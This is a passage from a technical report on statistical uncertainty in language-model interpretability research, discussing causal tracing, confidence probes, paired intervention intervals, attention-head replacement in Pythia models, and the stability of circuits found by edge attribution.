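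Some prompts can be completed without knowing the subject, such as "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice", which leads to "hockey" whoever X is. For 22 of the facts, corrupting the subject raised the probability of the original prediction, and for 37 more it lowered the probability by less than 40%. Another eight prompts contain the word "not", so the supposedly correct completion makes the sentence false.

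### How the mechanism differs between scenarios

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 high-probability predictions from each scenario. Only exact fact recall showed the expected peak in the middle-layer MLP blocks at the subject's last token. For guesswork and generic language modelling, the important states were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristics recall, no position was decisive. Results from the two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions.

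They then traced a mixture of 330 predictions from exact recall, 340 from heuristics and 330 from guesswork. The mixture reproduced the published peak at the subject's last token, although two-thirds of the predictions came from scenarios that don't show that peak on their own. A researcher who saw only the pooled result would have had no reason to suspect a mixture.

A second method, attention knockout, prevents the last position in the prompt from attending to earlier positions across a window of nine layers. The table shows the approximate reduction in the probability of GPT-2 XL's prediction, relative to its original value. The last row is from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues that did not sort its predictions.

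| Predictions | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | Close to 0 | 20% |
| Unsorted | 60% | 45% |

The unsorted figures fall between those for exact recall and guesswork, as a mixture of the two would. Heuristics recall is also a mixture. Blocking the subject raised the probability of predictions based on prompt bias and slightly lowered it for those based on name bias, so the average effect is near zero because the two changes offset each other.

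The scenarios also differ in ways other than mechanism. Exact recall uses famous subjects, guesswork uses obscure ones, and heuristics recall uses names that don't exist. Some of the contrast might come from how familiar a name is, or from the higher probabilities that usually go with exact recall. Normalising the effects reduces the influence of those higher probabilities, and it weakened the peak in the mixed sample.

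PRISM uses several wordings to select its predictions, but each causal trace starts from the prediction's probability after one wording. The sample includes several wordings of the same fact as separate data points. For GPT-2 XL, the 1,000 exact-recall prompts cover at most 191 facts. If half the variance in the measured effects came from differences between facts, those prompts would provide only as much information as about 320 independent ones.

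The same clustering could also affect a test in which a small neural network identified the scenario from causal tracing results alone. The network was right 72% to 78% of the time, where chance is 25%. Unless all the prompts about each fact were kept together in either the training set or the test set, it could have gained some of that accuracy by recognising facts it had seen in training.

### Tests on newer models

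Factual recall may occur in different places in models newer than GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP blocks at the subject's last token generally had the largest effect. In the Qwen models, early attention blocks also mattered, sometimes more than the MLP blocks.

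The conclusion depends partly on the intervention. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues restored a clean state and then corrupted one block's contribution to it. Corrupting the most important attention layer removed only 8% of the restoration effect, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer. When they completely blocked the output of five consecutive layers, the early attention layers appeared important again. They attribute the conflict to attention's ability to pass information along other routes.

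For each model, the study used 100 correctly completed CounterFact sentences, with one wording per fact and no sorting by scenario. If the proportions from the GPT-2 XL audit held here, only about 40 of the 100 would be candidates for exact recall. The mix could also vary between models, so a difference between Qwen and Llama might reflect how often each relies on shortcuts. Repeating the comparison on PRISM datasets for both models would show whether it does.

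Even a sample containing only recalled answers could include false ones. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a model can use the real association between Barack Obama and Chicago to produce the false statement that he was born there. Such errors follow a recall process similar to that of correct answers. For LLaMA, methods that try to detect false answers from internal states had AUROCs of only about 48 to 69 on these errors. PRISM's exact-recall set accepts only correct predictions, so it excludes these errors and can't show how their mechanism differs from that of correct recall.

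### Token probability as a baseline for stated confidence

Researchers also use token probabilities as a baseline when they study a model's internal signals of confidence. A signal that only repeats the answer's probability adds nothing to what they could already read from the output.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, applied this test to Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions and then saw each question and answer again, with an instruction to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers summarised the log probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then tried to predict the stated confidence from these summaries, from the model's internal state at the line break just after the answer,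 or from both:

```
unique R² = R²(internal state and token probabilities) - R²(token probabilities alone)
```

A regression on the six summaries predicted 10% of the variance in stated confidence on held-out questions (R² = 0.10). Adding the internal state at layer 40 raised R² by 0.38, so the state contains a good deal of information that the summaries lack. The increase may be an underestimate, because another analysis in the same paper, which set the regression's penalty differently, predicted about 75% of the variance from states at the same position.

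Interventions suggest that the model uses this state. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer, which lowered the stated confidence. Restoring the clean state at the line break in layer 25 then recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. Moving the state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse raised it. The line break had the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. However, removing its information from Magistral had no clear effect, probably because the reasoning text carried the same information.

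An internal signal that goes beyond token probability doesn't necessarily predict correctness better. The mean log probability of the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 75, compared with 71 for Gemma's stated confidence.

The baseline is easier to beat because all its probabilities come from one wording of each question. If stated confidence depended entirely on the average log probability over many wordings, a value from one wording would measure that average with error and so explain less of the variance. This measurement error could account for the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.48 only if differences between wordings made up about 79% of the variance in log probability. That seems too high, but the error could explain part of the gap. A stronger baseline would include the mean and spread over ten or so paraphrases, along with the probabilities of competing answers.

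The stated confidence also depends on the prompt. Gemma had rated its answers in the first stage too, under a prompt that put the confidence instructions at the start. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63, even though the model always chose its most likely token. Kumaran and colleagues did not test paraphrases of either prompt, so they measured what the state adds to probabilities from a single wording, but not what it would add to an estimate that is stable across wordings.

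### Where answers and self-assessed knowledge come from

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, asked whether a model uses the same components to answer a question and to estimate its chance of being right. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. The probe read the model's final internal state just before the answer, and they used its output as a measure of the model's self-assessed knowledge. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, on five sets of questions.

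If the components are shared, restoring a state that recovers half of the correct token's lost probability should also recover half of the probe's lost confidence. Teplica and colleagues tested this with causal tracing on 100 CounterFact questions, excluding those where the correct first token had a probability of 0.05 or less. The prediction usually explained more than 60% of the variance across restored states. It fit better than chance, at the 5% level, in 403 of 414 model-question combinations.

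Other interventions showed a looser connection. The researchers switched off random sets of attention and MLP blocks to estimate how much each block contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The relationship between the two sets of contributions was usually statistically significant, but R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.53. Some overlap is almost inevitable, because the probe reads the same final state that the model converts into its answer. Switching off an early block can also damage the model's language in general, which would affect both measures even if the block had no specific role in confidence.

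These results may not extend to stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues intervened at the position that produces the first answer token, the kind of position the probe reads, and found no effect on the confidence Gemma later stated. A probe's estimate before the answer and a model's stated confidence after it could therefore depend on different computations.

Teplica and colleagues asked each question in one wording, so the probe learns the model's chance of being right under that wording alone. The overlap between components may also be specific to the wording. This is a serious possibility because Elhelo and colleagues found that the components needed for a fact in one question format had little effect in others. Tracing both the answer and the probe under several paraphrases of each question could test it.

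## Putting intervals on interventions and circuits

The effect of an intervention varies between prompts, just as token probabilities do, so an average effect needs an interval. A circuit needs one too, because researchers usually choose its parts by comparing thousands of average effects.

### Paired differences

To measure an effect, a researcher runs the model twice on each prompt, once untouched and once with part of its internal state replaced:

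```
effect on prompt i = (result with the replacement) - (result without it)
average effect     = mean of these effects over the prompts
```

The result can be a token probability or a logit difference. Here are invented logit differences for five prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
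| With the replacement | −1.6 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −1.66 to 2.46 |
| Effect | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.55 |

The replacement raised the logit difference on every prompt, and the interval for the effect is well above zero, even though the intervals in the top two rows overlap almost completely. As in a paired comparison of two models, subtracting within each prompt removes the differences in difficulty between prompts. A chart with separate error bars for the two conditions leaves out the interval for the effect, so it could wrongly suggest that the replacement did nothing.

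A probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes even when the logit difference shifts a lot, so an average effect on probability mainly reflects prompts where the model's probability was intermediate.

### Replacing attention heads in a name-completion task

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports paired effects for indirect object identification, a standard interpretability task. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Early in training, the Pythia models, which are open models with published training checkpoints, give the repeated name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary".

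The Pythia model with 160 million parameters (160M) performed worst after 2,000 training steps, when it ranked the correct name above the repeated one on only 32% of prompts and the average logit difference between them was −0.75. Both names were unlikely, with average probabilities of 0.012 for the correct name and 0.024 for the repeated one. The most likely token was neither name on nearly 99% of prompts, so the logit difference is a better measure here than the share of prompts on which the correct name ranks first among all tokens.

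Dahiya and Blondin suspected that certain attention heads were copying the repeated name into the prediction. (Attention heads are the parts of an attention block that move information separately.) They tested this at each model's low point:

1. On one set of prompts, replace each head's output separately and keep the heads whose replacement helps the correct name.
2. Rank these heads on a second set of prompts and fix the final list, which had 12 to 22 heads depending on the model.
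3. Calculate each head's average output at the last token over prompts in which no name repeats.
4. On new prompts with different names and templates, replace the heads' outputs with these averages and measure the effect.

Step 3 uses an average to avoid inserting any particular name from another prompt. Step 4 uses new prompts because some heads will have passed the selection by luck.

They used two measures. The two-name measure is the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. The three-name measure also includes an unrelated name that does not appear in the prompt:

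```
three-name margin = logit(correct) - max( logit(repeated), logit(unrelated) )
```

Suppose the logits are 2 for the correct name, 3 for the repeated name and 2.5 for the unrelated one. If the repeated name's logit falls to 1.5, the two-name measure rises by 1.5, but the three-name margin rises by only 0.5 because the unrelated name now has the higher logit of the two wrong names. The three-name margin is therefore harder to improve just by suppressing the repeated name.

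The table gives the average effects. The retrained 160M model is a separate training run with the same architecture as the released one.

| Model | Measure | Effect | Item-clustered 95% interval | Nested 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained 160M | Two-name | +0.180 | 0.110 to 0.248 | 0.004 to 0.362 |
| Retrained 160M | Three-name | +0.115 | 0.047 to 0.184 | −0.072 to 0.292 |
| Released 160M | Two-name | +0.804 | 0.657 to 0.958 | 0.529 to 1.132 |
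| Released 160M | Three-name | +0.501 | 0.346 to 0.655 | 0.209 to 0.846 |
| Released 410M | Two-name | +0.285 | 0.210 to 0.362 | 0.179 to 0.388 |
| Released 410M | Three-name | +0.226 | 0.146 to 0.309 | 0.103 to 0.345 |
| Released 1B | Two-name | +0.381 | 0.315 to 0.450 | 0.165 to 0.640 |
| Released 1B | Three-name | +0.139 | 0.069 to 0.208 | −0.064 to 0.404 |

Each model had 192 evaluation items, each a pair of names tested in both orders. The item-clustered bootstrap resamples items and keeps the two orders together, while the nested bootstrap also resamples templates.

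All eight item-clustered intervals are above zero, but with the nested bootstrap, the three-name intervals for the retrained 160M and 1B models include zero. Dahiya and Blondin therefore conclude only that the heads weaken the preference for the correct name over the repeated one. For those two models, the data don't show that replacing the heads also helps the correct name against other names.

### What three or four templates can support

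The released models had only three groups of templates and the retrained model had four, so even the nested intervals are probably too narrow. As in the earlier three-template example, a nested interval for a released model runs roughly from the lowest template average to the highest.

For the 1B model, the published two-name effect of 0.381 and interval of 0.165 to 0.640 imply template averages of about 0.17, 0.34 and 0.64, if the templates have equal weight. A rough t interval from those three averages runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. The same calculation puts the lower ends for the released 160M and 410M models close to zero. These results therefore don't firmly establish the two-name effect for any one model, but the effect was positive in all four, which is some evidence for it.

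Another experiment in the paper provides a more direct test of the intervals. Dahiya and Blondin repeated the replacement on different prompts for the two 160M models:

| Model | Measure | First effect | Effect on different prompts | Inside the first item-clustered interval? | Inside the first nested interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained 160M | Two-name | +0.180 | +0.319 | No | Yes |
| Retrained 160M | Three-name | +0.115 | +0.240 | No | Yes |
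| Released 160M | Two-name | +0.804 | +1.092 | No | Yes |
| Released 160M | Three-name | +0.501 | +0.410 | Yes | Yes |

The new estimates also have errors, so an occasional miss would be unsurprising. But if the new prompt sets were about as large as the old ones, the new and old estimates in the three misses differ by 2.5 to 2.8 standard errors, counting only the variation between items. The item-clustered intervals probably leave out a source of variation, and the templates are the obvious candidate.

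The repeat compared the selected heads with 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers. In the released 160M model, no comparison set had a two-name effect above +0.056. In the retrained model, one reached +0.316, close to the selected heads' +0.319, and at least one exceeded the selected heads on the three-name measure. An interval above zero shows that replacing these heads has an effect, but not that the effect is larger than that of replacing similar heads.

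The evidence that the heads copy names is stronger. Dahiya and Blondin changed only the information that the heads read from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting the other name. The heads then supported the substituted name, which raised the three-name margin by 0.212 to 0.972. All four nested intervals were above zero. These intervals are also more reliable, because this experiment used six to eight templates.

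None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. The effects of +0.180 and +0.804 come from two models with the same architecture, but the selected heads and training checkpoints also differed. In a related test on nine other 160M training runs, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second mention of the repeated name in the prompt itself. The logit difference rose in all nine runs, by 0.58 to 1.51. Treating each run as one observation gives a 95% t interval of 0.86 to 1.29 for the average increase over similar training runs.

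### Thousands of trials from a few positions

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use a Wilson interval over trials, which can be extremely narrow when a few conditions produce thousands of trials. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect a change to its own internal state. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens. In an injected run, the researchers add a vector associated with a concept to the internal state at one token's position, and the model should report that position's label. In a clean run, they add nothing, and the model should answer "none". Averaged over six labelling schemes, Qwen3-4B named the right position in 54% of injected runs, LLaMA-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. Guessing among the positions would give 10%.

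The test set has 100 concepts, 30 groups of ten tokens and ten positions. If every combination was a trial, each way of labelling the positions had 30,000 trials, and the Wilson interval for LLaMA's 45.8% accuracy with the letters A to J would run from 45.2% to 46.3%.

But there are only ten positions, and the model may locate changes more accurately at some than at others. Suppose accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across positions. A t interval that treated each position as one observation would extend about 11 points on either side of the average and be 19 times as wide as the Wilson interval.

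The right interval depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these ten positions, variation between them adds no uncertainty, as with a fixed list of templates. Trials that share a concept or a group of tokens would still need clustering. A claim about positions in general needs the wider interval, and even that assumes that these ten are representative.

The published accuracies show a similar problem with the labels. The position labels were digits, letters or number words, in their usual order or shuffled. LLaMA's accuracy ranged from 27% with shuffled number words to 72% with ordered digits. A t interval over the six settings runs from about 27% to 62%. This interval is only a rough guide because the settings are not a random sample, but it is much wider than any interval based on the number of trials.

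For an intervention, the number of distinct prompts can be smaller still. Zou and colleagues looked for "gate heads", which influence whether the model reports any change. They took the outputs of 32 heads from an injected run and inserted them into a clean run, which made the model report a position more often. All the published accuracies for clean runs are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each labelling probably had only 30 clean prompts. Taking replacement outputs from more injected runs would not increase that number. An interval for the effect should therefore be computed by resampling clean prompts, keeping all the measurements on each prompt together.

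The Wilson interval applies to the rate in one condition, not to the change between conditions. With a yes-or-no outcome, the paired effect on each trial is −1, 0 or 1, and the researcher can bootstrap the average of those values to get an interval for the change.

### From edge scores to circuits

To find a circuit, researchers commonly score every connection, or edge, between two components of the model, average each edge's score over many prompts, and keep the edges with the largest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examined how much the scores vary between prompts and how much the resulting circuits vary between datasets.

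To score an edge on one prompt, they replace what it carries with its value from a corrupted version of the prompt, then subtract the clean result from the patched one. An edge that supports the right answer therefore usually gets a negative score. (Causal tracing restores clean values instead, which reverses the sign.)

Calculating every score exactly takes a long time, because even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them all at once by multiplying the change in what each edge carries by the gradient of the result. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean when scores were exact, and often larger than the mean with EAP.

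The paper is inconsistent about which task these figures describe. According to the main text, the exact calculation used only the name-completion task, but the main plot's caption lists the task as Greater-Than, in which a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 23. The main plot is probably for Greater-Than, because the appendix has a matching plot for name completion and the limitations section mentions both tasks.

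An average score can be reliable even when scores vary widely between prompts. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is small enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one. Edges near the cutoff are harder to rank. Suppose two such edges have true averages of 0.010 and 0.011, each measured with a standard error of 10%. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will rank higher in about a quarter of datasets. A circuit can therefore change from one dataset to the next even when every average is fairly precise.

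Méloux and colleagues compare circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two 20-edge circuits share 14 edges, the overlap is 14/26, or 0.54. The table shows the average overlap between circuits found with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean prompts. "Circuit error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

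| Source of variation | Published average overlap | Overlap on the five shared combinations | Circuit error on the same five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the prompts | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The published averages are not directly comparable. Those for resampling and new datasets cover eight combinations of model and task, but the one for paraphrasing covers only five, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement task. In one of the extra combinations, the GPT-2 small circuit has a single edge, so its overlap is always 1.00.

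The values 0.561 and 0.799 are weak evidence for Méloux and colleagues' suggestion that the mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. A bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new dataset of the same size, but the overlaps were 0.43 and 0.75, respectively. The bootstrap circuits also had more than twice the error of the others. The experiments therefore probably differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets or circuits.

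As a tentative guideline, Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight combinations, only the single-edge circuit meets this standard. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. Replacing one edge lowers the overlap more in a small circuit, to 0.71 with six edges but only to 0.98 with 100.

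Reporting how often each edge appears gives more detail than a single overlap score because it shows which parts of the circuit are dependable. Across 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, found with varied data and settings, the most common edge appeared in 91.5% and the fiftieth most common in 49%.

Resampling prompts does not account for the choice of method. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, two variants of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, since circuits of these sizes can't overlap by more than 0.36. If a study's conclusion depends on particular edges, the researcher should check that they appear under more than one reasonable method.

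### Reducing the noise in edge scores

Part of the instability comes from approximating the scores, and a better approximation can reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps and calculates the gradient at each. If a_k is the value on an edge after k steps and g_k is the gradient there, the scores are:

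```
EAP-IG = (a_K - a_0) * (g_0 + g_1 + ... + g_(K-1)) / K
CEAP   = g_0*(a_1 - a_0) + g_1*(a_2 - a_1) + ... + g_(K-1)*(a_K - a_(K-1))
```

Suppose an edge's value goes from 0 to 0.9 in one step and to 1.0 in the next, with gradients of 2 and 10. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives a score of 1.0 × 6 = 6. CEAP multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8. Its score is lower because the steep gradient applied to only a small part of the change. The paper proves that when the result is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by how much patching each one changes the result, while EAP-IG can rank them wrongly.

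To test stability, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. Four circuits give six pairwise overlaps, but these aren't independent, so the standard deviation of the six is a poor basis for an interval.

The paper also shows a problem with normalised effects. For each prompt, it divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and scores the circuit by how far this ratio is from 1, so a perfect circuit scores 0. On one prompt, the score rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 with a larger circuit. Very high scores mostly occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero, which turned small absolute errors into huge ratios. When such ratios are averaged, a few prompts can determine the result.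 Dividing the circuit's average effect by the full model's average effect is usually more stable, and bootstrapping prompts gives an interval for that ratio.

### Why studies disagree about rewording

CEAP can't remove real differences between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, these circuits differed by template on all three tasks: name completion, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. The paper concludes that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible because the number of possible templates is effectively unlimited.

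This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The paper cites Méloux and colleagues as finding that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but it cites a 2025 version of their work, whose results may have been different.

The choice of tasks explains some of the conflict. The start of this report mentioned two groups of templates whose circuits barely overlapped. Both came from subject-verb agreement, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. But the choice of tasks can't explain all of the conflict, because the circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks.

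Pooling prompts is probably more important. Suppose half the prompts use one template and half use another, and the two templates rely on circuits with no edges in common. Averaging the scores over any large dataset would give the same circuit containing both sets of edges, so the overlap between datasets would be 1.00 even though no single prompt uses that combined circuit. If the researcher found a circuit for each prompt instead, the overlap would be 1.00 within a template and zero between templates. Single-prompt circuits are noisier than pooled ones, but noise alone would not make them cluster by template.

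Paraphrases may also change less than templates do. A paraphrase that replaces a few words can keep the order of the names or the position of the verb, while a new template may change both. To settle the question, a researcher could find one pooled circuit per template, using the same method and number of edges each time, and then compare the overlap between circuits from different templates with the overlap between circuits from two datasets that share a template. The interval should come from resampling templates.

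The comparison also needs a baseline from unrelated tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested whether models with mostly zero weights use more similar circuits for different templates. The overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but for one task, the overlap with other tasks rose by a similar amount. The models may have been reusing more of their components for everything.

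### One average from different computations

Averaging can hide differences in a model's answers as well as in its circuits. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B to count ten repetitions of "apple", with the instruction worded in five ways. The answers were 14, 10, 8, 10 and 8, which average to the correct count of 10 even though three of them were wrong.

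A t interval for the average answer runs from 7.0 to 13.0 and is centred on the right number. The share of correct answers is more informative. It was two out of five, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.12 to 0.77. Venkatesh ran each condition with ten random seeds, but the model always chose its most likely token, so all ten runs of a condition gave the same answer. Counting all 50 runs as separate observations would narrow the interval to between 0.28 and 0.54 without adding any information.

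Venkatesh also looked at how the model reached each answer by applying the unembedding matrix to its intermediate states and taking the highest-scoring number. The table shows that number before and after layer 26 of the 28-layer model.

| Wording | Number entering layer 26 | Number after its MLP block | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
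| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The model seems to have reached the two correct answers in different ways. With the "how many" wording, 10 was already ahead before layer 26, but with the "tally" wording, 8 was still ahead after that layer, so later layers must have moved 10 into the lead. An average over only the prompts with correct answers would therefore still combine two different processes.

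The MLP block may affect the original and "how many" wordings in similar ways, even though it changed the leading number only for the original. Both wordings had 10 in the lead before layer 26, and the MLP block then raised the wrong answer's logit relative to the correct one by 1.75 for the original and by 1.06 for "how many". The same mechanism could have operated in both cases, with only the larger increase being enough to change the leading number. The leading number alone can't distinguish this from two separate mechanisms.

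Venkatesh analysed only one prompt for each wording and acknowledges that a larger set would strengthen the conclusions. Testing each wording with different repeated words and list lengths would show how much its effect varies. One could then compute a separate interval for the MLP block's paired effect under each wording, before any averaging across wordings.
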